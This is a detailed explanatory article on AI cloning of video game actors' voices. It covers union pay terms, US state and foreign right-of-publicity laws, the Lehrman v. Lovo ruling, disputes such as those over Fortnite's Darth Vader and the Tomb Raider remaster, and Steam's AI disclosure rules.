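An earlier deal had already used the 300-line rate. In January 2024 SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, an AI voice company that had worked with game developers including Crytek and Hangar 13. The agreement allowed Replica to copy the voices of union members who consented and license the copies to studios. *Replica Studios AMA* (2024), a slide deck from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), lists the rate for a game released for sale as scale for every 300 lines or 3,000 words, plus the contract's session bonuses.

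| Term | Replica Studios, 2024 | Game contract, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for generated lines | Scale per 300 lines, plus bonuses | Scale per 300 lines, plus bonuses |
| Time limit | Three years for training general voice models, with pay | None for live use in a game |
| Deletion | Replica deletes the voice copy when the project or contract ends | No such duty in the employers' last offer |
| Size of the role | Expected number of lines, if known | Length of the role |

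The agreement angered many actors. The union had said that affected members of its voiceover community approved it, but Steve Blum, who has voiced game characters for decades, wrote on social media that nobody he knew of had done so. The union responded by publishing the full terms. Game Developer reported that the union described the agreement as a one-year experiment and acknowledged that the terms would inform its talks with the large game companies.

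That last point gave the critics a good reason to care about a contract with one small company. The 2025 agreement kept the price but apparently not the deletion rule. The price would probably have been the same anyway, because the game contract already set a rate of scale per 300 lines for carrying a performance into another game, and the 2025 clause refers to that older rule.

The deletion rule would have been worth having, because an actor whose replica stays on a studio's servers relies on the studio to ask before using it again, and on the usage report to find out if the studio didn't ask.

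### Whether a replica is cheaper than a recording

For a large part with a fixed script, generating the lines costs about the same as recording them at union minimums. A session fee buys either 300 generated lines or four hours with the actor, so the comparison depends on how many lines the actor can record in four hours. Recording 300 means finishing one every 48 seconds, including retakes and direction. At that speed, recording the captain's part would take eight sessions and cost $9,352, the same as generating it. At 400 lines a session, recording would take six sessions and cost $7,014. If the part were slow and emotional and the actor recorded only 200 lines a session, it would take twelve sessions and cost $14,028.

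For small parts, recording the actor tends to cost less than using a replica. The union's one-hour rate for a single voice is now about $585, and an hour would be enough to record a dockworker with 40 lines. Generating the same lines with a replica would cost a full session fee if part-blocks count as whole ones. A replica needs no booth, travel or scheduling around the actor, and the studio can rewrite a scene at any hour. The studio still has to pay for the software and for someone to listen to every line. These costs vary too much between studios for a general comparison to be much use.

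A live character is good value at 7.5 fees because no amount of recording could produce the same thing, but the large savings are elsewhere. An independently created replica costs less when the actor has less bargaining power, and Davis+Gilbert expect more producers to use AI to save money in this way. The presenter in *Harbour Nine* costs nothing in performers' pay because the face and voice belong to nobody, so a studio that only wanted to cut its wage bill would have more reason to invent a voice than to copy one.

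## What the law requires when a character copies a real person

A studio that has not signed the Interactive Media Agreement could hire an actor, copy his voice and pay him whatever he accepts, but it would still have to obey the law. In the United States, that mostly means state law. The states that have legislated on replicas regulate consent but let the two sides negotiate pay.

### The right of publicity

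New York protects living people's right of publicity in sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent and let that person sue. Legislators added voice in 1995, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap. California's equivalent, section 3344 of its Civil Code, forbids knowingly using someone's voice or likeness in products or advertising without consent, but the consent doesn't have to be in writing.

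Statutes that protect a person's voice are hard to apply to copied voices, because the person never spoke the words. The same problem arose before AI with human imitators. In 1988 the singer Bette Midler won an appeal over a Ford commercial for which the advertising agency had hired a sound-alike. The court found that section 3344 of the California Civil Code did not cover the imitation, because the voice in the commercial was the other singer's, but it let Midler sue under judge-made law.

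California's SB 1111, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026, amends section 3344 so that a voice or likeness includes a digital replica. The replica must be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), most California laws take effect on 1 January after signing, so the change should apply from the start of 2027. Actors may still be able to pursue older complaints, because the legislature's summary calls the change a clarification. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss a suit by David Greene, a former host at the US broadcaster NPR, over an AI voice in Google's NotebookLM.

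Free speech protections also limit this right, which could otherwise be used to block films about politicians. Section 3344 exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. It has no exemption for fiction, so courts weigh the First Amendment case by case. Right of Publicity Roadmap lists a suit by the rock band No Doubt against the game company Activision among the leading California cases.

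### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Actors who find a clone of their voice often also turn to copyright and trademark law. In July 2025, J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, considered nearly all of the possible claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025). The company, Lovo, had asked him to dismiss the case before trial, so he had to assume that the actors' allegations were true.

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York, and Sage's credits include a Marvel video game. Each sold recordings to an anonymous buyer on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Lehrman's buyer paid him $1,200 and guaranteed that the recordings and scripts would be used only for research. Sage's buyer paid her $400 for what he described as test scripts for radio advertisements, and said they would be used only internally. Both buyers worked for Lovo, which sells AI voice-overs by subscription, and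 Sage's was allegedly one of its founders. In July 2023 the two actors heard a podcast with an AI narrator that sounded exactly like Lehrman. They then found that Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman". Lovo said that it had permission and that sales were negligible.

**Copyright** in a recording covers only the actual sounds fixed in it, so it did not protect the actors' voices. US law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely. The clones spoke new sentences, so they imitated the actors without reproducing their recordings. Sage could still sue over a clip of her real recording that Lovo had played to investors. The judge dismissed the claim that Lovo infringed copyright by training its software on the recordings, but only because the actors had not explained in their complaint what training involves, and he allowed them to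 try again.

Game actors would often have a weaker copyright claim than Lehrman and Sage, who could plausibly say they still owned their recordings because Fiverr's terms gave voice-over buyers limited rights. A studio that pays for a session usually takes the copyright, so the actor has no copyright in the recording to sue over.

**Trademark** law protects signs that show buyers where a product comes from. The judge accepted that a voice can sometimes be such a sign, and he rejected Lovo's argument that only celebrities could claim one. But Lehrman's and Sage's clients were buying the voice itself. The judge compared the case to an earlier one about a calendar with photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth. The court in that case allowed the calendar because the pictures showed what was in it, not who had made it.

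He also worried about treating a voice as a trademark. Trademark law does not require intent, so an established actor could sue a newcomer who happened to sound similar. Trademarks can also pass to someone else. The ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which used trademark rights to stop his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. These problems seem a strong argument for a separate law on voices, since a publicity statute can require knowledge or exempt fiction without changing trademark law.

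Three kinds of claim survived in full, and each matters to studios.

- *Breach of contract.* The promises in the Fiverr chat could bind Lovo even though its staff had used screen names. A producer who tells an actor in a chat message that a recording is "only for testing" may have made a contract.
- *The right of publicity.* Lovo pointed out that New York had expressly covered digital replicas of dead performers, and argued that the state must therefore have left out the living. The judge disagreed. New York's highest court had already held, in a case about a game, that a computer-generated image can be someone's portrait, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. Giving the clones invented names made no difference.
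- *Consumer protection.* Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to voices that it allegedly had no right to sell. The judge wrote that the subscribers could themselves be liable to the actors. A studio that picks the captain's voice from a generator's menu therefore cannot rely on the generator's terms of service, and should ask the supplier for the speaker's written consent.

The ruling on time limits matters most for characters that generate speech live. A New York publicity claim normally expires a year after first publication. The judge thought it plausible that Lovo had restarted that period because its software kept producing new clips. On that reasoning, a studio that released a shopkeeper with a voice copied without consent could face a new claim for as long as the character kept generating speech.

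The other claims failed. False advertising did not apply because Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones. Fraud damages in New York cover only money lost, and Lovo had paid both actors. The judge gave the actors 14 days to say whether they would rewrite the training claim and told Lovo to answer the remaining claims. Their proposed class action on behalf of other voice actors also continued. The ruling shows which claims an actor can bring, but Lovo could still contest the facts.

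### When a consent clause is void

Lovo had no signed consent to copy anyone. More often a studio does have a signed contract, with a sentence about "any technology now known or later devised" somewhere in it. California's AB 2602, which became Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, and New York's New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) deal with that sentence. Under both, a clause is unenforceable for new performances by a replica if all of these are true:

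1. It allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with clear terms that the person signed, nor a union whose contract expressly covers replicas.

The law voids a clause only if it fails on every point, so a studio can save one by describing the uses properly, even if the actor has no lawyer. A vague clause that signs away far more can also stand if the actor's lawyer negotiated the deal. Agents don't count as lawyers, so an actor with only an agent has the same protection as one with no representation.

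Under both laws, a clause that doesn't describe the intended uses is still enforceable if those uses are consistent with the contract and with the "fundamental character" of what the person recorded. Neither law defines that phrase. It probably allows a studio to generate a few more lines for the same character, but probably not to turn a children's narrator into a voice for horror games.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) calls the California and New York statutes substantially identical, but they define a replica differently. California's definition requires that the copy be "readily identifiable" as the person, while New York's requires that a layperson be unable to readily tell it from the person's authentic voice or likeness. A slightly metallic copy of a famous voice could therefore count as a replica in California but not in New York. New York's definition also suits character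 actors badly, because a character's growl may not sound much like the actor's authentic voice.

New York's third condition is also worded more clumsily. Read literally, it might let a studio bind an actor who has no lawyer by putting clear terms in a separately signed document, even if those terms don't describe the uses. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the statute's purpose, but a careful studio should not rely on it when drafting a contract.

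California's law applies to replica performances fixed on or after 1 January 2025, whatever the date of the contract. Old agreements with broad technology clauses therefore need checking before a studio relies on them. If a clause is unenforceable, the rest of the contract stays in force. Both sections only remove the studio's permission and don't provide damages, so the actor has to sue over the copy itself, usually under the right of publicity.

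### Copies of the dead, and Tennessee's wider right

California and New York have separate provisions for dead people, while Tennessee covers the living and the dead in one statute. California's AB 1836 amended section 3344.1 of the Civil Code (text at Counsel Stack). New York changed its law through New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025), one of two laws Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. It took effect on signing, according to the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp. Tennessee's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act* (the ELVIS Act) passed as Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) and has applied since 1 July 2024.

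| | California, AB 1836 | New York, S. 8391 | Tennessee, ELVIS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the right | Dead people whose voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died | Dead professional actors, singers, dancers and musicians who had their permanent home in New York | Everyone, living or dead |
| Forbidden without consent | Making, distributing or offering a replica in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording | Knowingly using an unauthorised replica in an audiovisual work, sound recording or live musical performance | Knowingly using a voice or likeness to advertise or sell; knowingly making an unauthorised one public; distributing a tool whose main purpose is to copy a particular person, knowing that the person has not agreed |
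| Time after death | 70 years | 40 years | Ten years, then until the heirs leave it unused for two years |
| Exempt uses | News and sport; comment, criticism, satire and parody; documentary or biographical portrayal of the person; fleeting use | Parody, satire, comment and criticism; news; documentaries, docudramas and biography; portrayal of performers as themselves, except in live music; incidental use | News and sport; comment, criticism, satire and parody; portrayal of people as themselves; fleeting use, all only as far as the First Amendment protects them |

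California's rule on dead celebrities used to exempt films, plays and other entertainment. AB 1836 ended that exemption for replicas and set minimum damages of $10,000. A game seems to meet the law's definition of an audiovisual work, a series of related images that people view with a machine.

New York's amendment, S. 8391, is a clear example of a legislature separating disclosure from consent. Under the old law, a producer was liable only if the public was likely to think that the estate had approved the replica, and a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and advertisements was a complete defence. The amendment removed both the requirement and the defence. A disclaimer such as "this performance was not authorised by the actor's family" would once have protected a game studio, but it would now show that the studio knew it had no permission.

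In California, a studio that wants to copy a dead actor needs consent from people who together hold more than half of the rights. If the actor did not assign the rights and left a spouse and two children, the spouse holds exactly half, so the studio also needs at least one child's agreement. Heirs cannot recover damages for uses that happened before they registered their claim with the Secretary of State, who publishes the register online. The register is therefore a sensible place for a studio to start, but a missing name does not amount to permission.

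Tennessee's act goes further than either because it protects the living and does not require the use to be an advertisement. It defines a voice as a sound, real or simulated, that listeners can readily identify and attribute to a particular person, so the problem in Midler does not arise. Its unusual provision on tools would cover a model trained only on one actor's recordings, but probably not a general voice generator, whose main purpose is not to copy one particular person. The right can last indefinitely after death if the heirs start using it within the first ten years (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024).

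### The captain's actor as a non-union hire

Suppose a studio without a union contract makes *Harbour Nine*. It pays the captain's actor $800 for an afternoon of recording. He has an agent but no lawyer, and his one-page contract lets the studio "use and adapt the artist's voice with any technology, for any purpose". The studio then generates all 2,400 lines.

The clause is probably unenforceable in California because the replica does work he would have done in person, "any purpose" doesn't describe the intended uses, and he was represented by an agent rather than a lawyer. The studio's best argument is that the exception applies, since the contract was for the captain and the replica speaks only as the captain. That might well work for the 2,400 lines. If the studio used the voice for a bartender in another game or for a rum advertisement, that argument would fail and he could sue under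 section 3344. He could also ask for an order to take the copy down, a remedy California added in October 2025, according to Hunton's *California Adds Injunctive Relief to its Right of Publicity Statute* (2025). He would still have to show that listeners can readily identify him despite the growl, and the studio might raise a free speech defense.

The studio could have avoided most of this by using the captain's consent form from the union example. The form specifies the character, the number of lines and the kind of content, probably in enough detail to bind an actor who has no lawyer. He would still be paid $800, while the union contract requires $9,352 for the same lines. California's law helps him know what he is selling but doesn't regulate the price.

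The ELVIS Act doesn't regulate the wording of consent clauses or require written consent. In Tennessee, a clause allowing use for "any purpose" may therefore cover both the bartender and the rum advertisement, unless the actor can challenge the contract on ordinary grounds, such as that the studio misled him.

The result reverses if the studio never hired him and built the captain's voice from his podcast. Tennessee's act covers the game itself, and he would not have to show that the voice helped to sell something. The exemption for portraying people as themselves does not protect the studio, because the captain is an invented character speaking in a real man's voice. The studio's only remaining defence would be the First Amendment.

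A studio that sells through an online store reaches buyers in both states, so it cannot safely follow only the weaker rule. In the Lovo case, the judge accepted that advertising online and selling to New York customers was enough, at that stage of the case, to count as use in New York. The cheapest precaution is to get specific, separately signed consent from every actor, wherever the actor lives.

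### Congress and the state laws

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over replicas of a person's voice and likeness. In an August 2025 letter supporting New York's bill, SAG-AFTRA (2025) described the act as pending in both the Senate and the House, with support from studios, record labels, social media platforms and AI developers. It appears not to have become law by early December 2026, and if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that musicians suing the AI music company Suno over songs that evoke named artists are still relying on the laws of more than a dozen states, which they would have less reason to do if a federal right existed.

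Studios should treat state AI laws as binding despite federal efforts to override (pre-empt) them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws. On 11 December 2025, the day Hochul signed S. 8391, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute. NO FAKES would override some state laws if enacted. The version introduced in April 2025 exempted state replica statutes that existed at the start of that year, which would have protected the ELVIS Act but not later changes such as S. 8391.

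### Denmark, the United Kingdom, China and Japan

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed a change to copyright law that would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face or voice without their consent. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The government wanted the law to take effect on 31 March 2026. A studio selling in Denmark should check whether parliament has adopted the bill, and in what form.

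The United Kingdom has no right of publicity. Performers can sue for passing off over a false endorsement. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002 after a radio station used a doctored photograph of him. The performers' rights in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 cover copies of a recorded performance but not new lines in an imitated voice. Data protection law may help when a company trains a model on recordings of an identifiable person. In December 2024, the government opened a consultation that included the question of whether performers need more protection.

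Article 1023 of China's Civil Code applies the rules on a person's image to their voice. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court relied on it to rule for a voice artist. A company that had recorded the artist's audiobooks gave the recordings to a software firm, which used them to make a text-to-speech product that later appeared in an app. The court held that owning the copyright in the recordings did not give the company permission to clone the voice, and awarded the artist 250,000 yuan. Game studios that own voice actors' session recordings are in much the same position as that company.

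On 30 September 2026, the Tokyo District Court issued Japan's first ruling to recognise a right in one's voice. Kenjiro Tsuda, who voices Kento Nanami in the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, had sued over a TikTok account called "Nanami", which used an AI copy of his voice to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends. The operator argued that the voice only resembled Tsuda's. The court ruled that the use infringed Tsuda's publicity rights but refused to order the videos deleted because the account had already closed (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*). It based its decision on the operator's obvious intention to exploit the commercial appeal of Tsuda's voice, which a little-known actor might find much harder to prove than a star would.

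## Disputes over copied voices in games

The Lovo case reached a judge's ruling, but the disputes below that have ended did so with a software patch, a revised contract or an actor giving up a role. The problem with consent was different in each. Sometimes nobody had asked the actor, and sometimes the actor or the heirs had agreed but somebody else objected.

### Fortnite: consent without bargaining

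Epic Games added the AI Darth Vader to *Fortnite* on 16 May 2025. Before he died, James Earl Jones had given Disney permission to preserve his voice with AI, according to Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice*. Players soon got Vader to swear and use slurs (LeBlanc 2025, *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Complaint Against Epic Games*), and Epic had to release an urgent update to stop it.

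On 19 May, SAG-AFTRA (2025) filed a charge accusing Llama Productions, which Epic wholly owns, of changing the terms of employment on its own by using AI voices "to replace bargaining unit work". A bargaining unit is the group of workers whom a union represents at a company. The union's complaint wasn't about the permission or the swearing, and the charge doesn't mention Jones. The law firm Proskauer also sees the process, not the technology, as the main issue in the dispute.

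An American employer with a unionised workforce generally has to bargain before it changes pay or conditions, even after the old contract has expired. In May 2025 the actors' contract had expired and they were on strike. The timing of the charge probably mattered too. The game companies had made their last written offer on AI a week before Vader appeared, so the charge put pressure on one of them as the talks were nearing their end.

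Epic did not immediately respond to the charge, according to the news agency report in Newsday. Gaming Amigos, relying on posts on X, reported that the union had withdrawn the charge by 31 July 2025, three weeks after members ratified the new contract. Neither side had confirmed the withdrawal. If the report is right, the labour board never decided whether a company must bargain before using an approved replica in place of the actors who used to imitate a voice.

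Epic could have avoided the charge by notifying the union before release and offering to negotiate. A studio can find out whether it needs to do the same by asking who did this work in earlier games and whether a union represents them. The 2025 contract has made that question easier to answer for most replicas, because a company that follows terms it has already bargained is in a much stronger position. The contract may not help actors who imitate Vader, though, because Jones gave his permission to Disney, so another replica of the voice might fall under the exception for replicas from authorised third parties.

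### Tomb Raider: a supplier used AI unseen

In August 2025, Aspyr updated *Tomb Raider IV–VI Remastered*, its collection of older games about the explorer Lara Croft. French fans thought that Croft suddenly sounded robotic, according to AP's *Is AI a threat to jobs?* Françoise Cadol has voiced Croft in French since 1996. WN Hub's *The French voice actress for Lara Croft accused Aspyr Media* reports that she learned of the imitation from players, who had posted videos comparing the old and new versions. Cadol, who told AP "My voice belongs to me," had not recorded the new lines or agreed to any copy.

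Cadol wanted Aspyr to withdraw the collection from sale and tell her how many copies it had sold. WN Hub calls her action a legal complaint, while PC Gamer, relying on French press reports, calls it a cease and desist, which is a formal demand, not a lawsuit. Lene Bastos, who voiced Croft in Brazilian Portuguese, said her performance had been altered in the same way.

Aspyr blamed a contractor. According to Spilled's *French voice actor takes legal action after finding AI clone*, the company admitted that AI speech had got into the French and Brazilian Portuguese versions, and possibly others, and promised to replace it with real recordings. On 20 September (WN Hub, 2025), it announced an update that removed all the AI voice-over. The apology quoted in Time Extension's *Not Cool. Not Classy* (2025) was to customers for "any inconvenience" and did not mention the actresses. No ruling or settlement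 on Cadol's demands appears to have become public since.

If Aspyr's account is true, the company released new French dialogue without asking when the actress had recorded it. Asking would have exposed the problem, because there was no recording session. A studio can routinely match every new line to a dated session or to a signed consent for a replica. It also helps to have a fluent speaker listen before release, since fans noticed the problem just by listening.

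The studio's contract with its supplier should also address copied voices. If the *Harbour Nine* studio pays an agency for a French version, the contract can forbid synthetic voices without the studio's written approval and require the agency to hand over the original session files and the actors' consent forms. It can also make the agency pay for replacement recordings and any claims if it uses synthetic voices without approval. Even then, the studio would be the company selling the game, and the actor would still complain to the studio first.

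### Fan-made modifications: no consent at all

A mod is a change to a game that players make and usually give away. In July 2023 a modder of the fantasy game *Skyrim* published a list of actors whose voices other modders had cloned for pornographic mods. None of the actors had agreed. The voice actors' association NAVA asked the game's makers for support, and PC Gamer reported the reaction in *Anger from voice actors as NSFW mods use AI deepfakes*.

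The mods were on Nexus Mods, a large site for sharing them. Its April 2023 policy, quoted by Twinfinite, was that AI-generated content broke no rule but that the site might remove it after "a credible complaint from an affected creator/rights holder". Actors therefore had to find each mod and complain about it. The policy protected dead actors even less. FRVR reported that someone had used AI to put the late Kevin Conroy's voice into the game *Batman: Arkham Origins*. Conroy, who would have had the clearest grounds for complaint, could not make one.

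Some modders answered that people had long made explicit scenes by splicing together an actor's original lines, and that few had objected. Kotaku found this argument in a Reddit thread that moderators eventually locked. The community had been inconsistent, but that doesn't mean the actors had agreed to either practice. Splicing also limits modders to words the actor recorded, while voice cloning lets them produce any sentence.

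A writer at PC Gamer made a better case for leniency. Cloned voices in mods angered him less than those in commercial games because fans make mods out of love and usually for no money, though he still did not think the cloning was acceptable. The mod's content matters more to the actor than the modder's motive, since a free pornographic mod can harm a reputation more than a paid mod that adds a few quest lines.

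Courts may help actors less against modders than against companies. The Tokyo ruling for Kenjiro Tsuda, also over a fan-style use of a character, relied on the account operator's intention to exploit Tsuda's commercial appeal. That intention would be hard to show for a free mod. Tennessee's law doesn't require a sale, but an actor would still have to identify the modder, who may be anonymous and abroad.

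A contract could not have prevented these clones, because the actors had none with the modders. Mod sites and voice-cloning companies have to do the checking. A mod site could ask uploaders whose voice they used and require proof of permission before publication, so that actors no longer have to search for violations. For voice-cloning companies, proof of the speaker's permission would be a better check than payment. Kotaku noted that ElevenLabs let only paying subscribers clone voices, which may make users easier to trace but doesn't show that the speaker consented.

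A game studio can state in its modding terms that permission to change the game does not include permission to copy the actors' voices. It can also file complaints itself, since it normally owns the rights to the recordings. The *Harbour Nine* studio should probably promise its actors that it will file them, because a player who has heard 2,400 lines from the captain has plenty of clean audio to copy.

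The problem has since spread beyond mods. Doug Cockle, the English voice of Geralt in the *Witcher* games, complained in August 2026 that anyone can copy his voice and make it say things that have nothing to do with him. He does not object to the technology itself, according to GSPlus' *Geralt hangja rongyosra perelné az AI-platformokat, amelyek engedély nélkül használják a hangját*.

### Permission from the wrong party

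A company may have signed permission from someone who had no right to give it, as the software firm in the Beijing audiobook case did. A game publisher could cause the same problem by licensing its session recordings to a sequel's developer, a dubbing agency or a toy maker, each of which could honestly believe it has permission.

Actors accused SAG-AFTRA of something similar over its 2024 agreement with Replica Studios, which one of them called "garbage", according to RightsTech's *Gaming voice actors blindsided by 'garbage' union AI deal* (2024). The accusation was only partly fair, because Replica still needed each actor's consent. But the union had settled the price and conditions without most actors' involvement, and those terms will shape the offers that even a reluctant actor receives.

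Whoever offers the voice, the studio should see a document signed by the speaker and check that it covers both a replica and the planned use. If the performer is dead, the studio needs the document that gives the heirs or a company the right to act on the performer's behalf. A licence from the owner of the recordings only allows the studio to play them.

### Consent that was too broad

In August 2023, voice actors objected to Hi-Rez Studios contracts that allowed the company to clone their voices with AI, even after their deaths. The studio promised to revise the contracts after public criticism and pressure from unions, according to the OECD's *Video Game Studios Face Backlash Over AI Voice Cloning Without Actor Consent* (2023). This source is an entry in an incident database whose summaries are AI-generated.

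Actors do not always notice such clauses. The performer Veffer told Inverse that a client began using AI voices after they had started working together. Veffer had signed a contract allowing use "in perpetuity" without realising what that could mean.

Tech4Gamers' *Apex Legends Voice Actors Forced To Train Generative AI* reports that all 32 members of the French cast of Electronic Arts' shooter *Apex Legends* were asked to let AI train on their recordings, and all refused. Pascale Chemin, who voices the character Wraith, revealed this in February 2025. The actors' statement said they were being asked to train the AI "that will replace us tomorrow". 80 Level noted that the message did not name the company, although the actors Chemin tagged all work on the game.

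The request still put the cast in a bad position. Chemin wrote that she felt forced to give up the role. Studios should let actors keep their roles even if they refuse to have their voices used for AI training, because consent means little if an actor who refuses loses the part.

Broad contract terms were still appearing in 2026. In June, *Hasbro Tries To Force Child Actors Into Signing AI Voice Contracts* (Walker, 2026) reported on an open letter defending the young cast of the cartoon *Peppa Pig*. Contracts for children raise a further difficulty, since an adult normally signs for them and a copy of their voice can outlast their childhood. On 23 October, the British actors' union Equity warned members about a game casting that asked them to assign all their rights to the publisher, allow AI training on their voices and accept a single fee. Equity's *Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game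 Casting* (2026) explains that the publisher could then use the AI voice in a sequel for no extra pay, or to express views the actor doesn't hold.

The same month, a vocalist who performs monsters accused Microsoft and its studio The Coalition of appropriating his recordings for *Gears of War: E-Day* to train AI, according to PlayGround.ru's *Разработчиков Gears of War*. In June the game's creative director had said that the studio used no generative AI in development, according to GamingBolt's *Gears of War*. Both statements could be true, because a contract can give a publisher training rights that it has not yet used. The American game contract also gives creature performers little protection, because a replica must be identifiable as the performer and few people could recognise a man from his roar.

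The remedy for all of these disputes is consent that names the game, the character and the use, as the union contract and the California and New York statutes already encourage. Such consent can be narrow, as it was for *The Witcher 3*. Jacek Rozenek, the Polish voice of Geralt, had a stroke that changed his voice, and he agreed to let the developer, CD Projekt, use AI on his lines in a new expansion so that he would sound as he used to. The AI changed the sound of his own performance and did not take over his job. VGC's *The Witcher 3 expansion uses AI to adjust Geralt's Polish voiceover* (2026) reported this on 11 November, and CD Projekt called it "a special case", according to PC Gamer's *CD Projekt used AI to modify the voice of Geralt's Polish actor*.

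In March 2026 Ben Diskin, who had voiced the hero of *Mega Man 11*, turned down the next game, *Mega Man: Dual Override*. He said he had been offered a written guarantee that his voice would never be used for AI development, but that Capcom, the publisher, had decided against a union contract, according to Push Square's *I Need a Union Contract to Feel Safe* (2026). His caution seems reasonable, because an actor who suspects a breach of a private promise has to find the evidence and pay the lawyer himself, whereas a union can pursue the company for him.

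### Embark: consent that audiences still rejected

Embark Studios, the maker of the online shooters *The Finals* and *ARC Raiders*, met objections to its use of AI voices even though its actors had agreed to it. The studio pays actors for their recording sessions and, in some cases, for a licence to turn their voices into text-to-speech, according to Insider Gaming. Game8 says the licences are for lines that matter less to immersion, such as callouts when a player marks something on the map for teammates.

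PCGamesN's *Arc Raiders has been cutting back its AI voices* reports that the game's design director, Virgil Watkins, said the tools had let the team include voiced characters when it lacked the capacity to record them. Neil Newbon, an actor known for *Baldur's Gate 3*, argued in 2025 that once the game was a hit, the studio could afford to bring its actors back and record the lines properly.

In March 2026 Embark's chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, said that the studio had re-recorded some lines with actors and that *Arc Raiders* now had fewer AI lines than at launch. He conceded that "a real professional actor is better than AI". Newbon praised the change, according to FRVR's *Arc Raiders devs deserve “props” for replacing AI voices* (2026). Söderlund did not give up the technology, though, and told interviewers that the team could use it to try 15 versions of a line before deciding which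 to record. PC Gamer doubted that the re-recordings signalled a larger change. By November a developer was again defending the AI voices, saying that actors "would just go crazy" reading so many lines, according to GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders had to use AI voices, dev insists*.

Nobody in this dispute accused Embark of copying an actor without permission. The critics disliked how the lines sounded, or thought that a successful studio should pay people to perform them, and a signed licence resolves neither complaint. *ARC Raiders* remained very popular, so it is more accurate to say that critics rejected the voices than that players as a whole did.

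A studio can test for this problem by playing generated lines to people outside the team before release, and can keep synthetic speech to short, functional phrases. It could also apply Newbon's argument by agreeing in the contract to re-record the main roles if sales pass a set figure. In *Harbour Nine*, the captain is most likely to draw this criticism because he has long story scenes and players will listen to him closely. At union minimums, recording his lines costs about the same as generating them, so the studio would do better to record him.

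## What game stores require developers to tell players

*ARC Raiders* has an AI disclosure on its Steam page, as should every other game on Steam with generated voices. Developers write these disclosures in the Content Survey, a questionnaire they must finish before Valve reviews a game for release. Valve designed the AI questions to benefit players, and the questions barely cover the performers whose voices a game copies.

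### Filling in the Content Survey

The survey begins with general questions, which produce age ratings for several regions. Questions about violent and sexual material come next, followed by questions about generative AI.

Since January 2026 Valve has asked developers two questions about AI, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*. The first is whether they used AI to generate content for the game, its store page or its marketing. The *Harbour Nine* studio has to answer yes because of the captain's 2,400 lines and the presenter. The presenter's advertisement counts too, even though New York's law exempts it from a label. The second is whether the game uses AI to create images, audio, text or other content while people play. The studio has to answer yes to this as well because of the shopkeeper.

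The studio then describes its use of AI, and Valve prints the description on the store page under the heading "AI Generated Content Disclosure". For the shopkeeper, the studio must also tell Valve how it will stop the software from generating illegal content. When the policy was new, Valve said it would show customers as much of the disclosure as it could, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Steam pages will now disclose which games use AI-generated content*, so it is safer for a studio to write every answer as if players will read it.

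The survey does not require a notice inside the game or in its advertisements, so someone who receives *Harbour Nine* as a gift may never see the statement. In a player survey reported in WN Hub's *Only 8% of gamers are strictly against AI-generated content in Steam games*, 10.9% of respondents never read the AI section of a store page and another 44.7% only glanced at it.

According to Valve's documentation, a developer can't edit the survey alone after a game has passed review. It has to send Steam Support a summary of the changes, name the affected answer and explain how a tester can reach the new content. Suppose *Harbour Nine* launched with a French cast of human actors and the studio later patched in synthetic French voices for a new chapter. The statement on the store page would then be out of date, and the studio would have to ask Valve to reopen the survey. A supplier can cause this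 problem without the studio noticing, as Aspyr found with *Tomb Raider*.

Valve's survey covers consent only indirectly, through the developer's promise of no infringing content. Valve doesn't ask whether the studio copied a real person's voice, or for a signed consent form. A studio with signed forms from its actors could therefore submit the same answers as one that cloned actors' voices from podcasts.

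An actor who finds a clone of his voice in a Steam game has no obvious complaint form to use. Valve has forms for copyright and trademark complaints, but the Lovo ruling shows that both kinds of law fit a voice poorly. His remaining options are the general report any customer can make or a lawyer's letter.

### From proof to description

In 2023, Valve wanted developers to prove that they had rights to the data used to train their AI tools, which few people using a general-purpose generator could have done. The requirement would have helped performers, because a studio using a voice model would have had to show whose recordings went into it. In January 2024, Valve replaced it with a promise that the game contains no illegal or infringing content and a description of how the game uses AI. Its reviewers have since judged AI output by the same standards as everything else in a game.

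Steam's 2024 wording covered any content made with the help of AI during development, giving "art/code/sound/etc" as examples. Developers could not tell which uses they had to disclose. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* lists some of the unclear cases, including a generative Photoshop tool used on concept art that the public would never see, a few snippets of AI-generated code, and a spreadsheet that someone in marketing made with AI.

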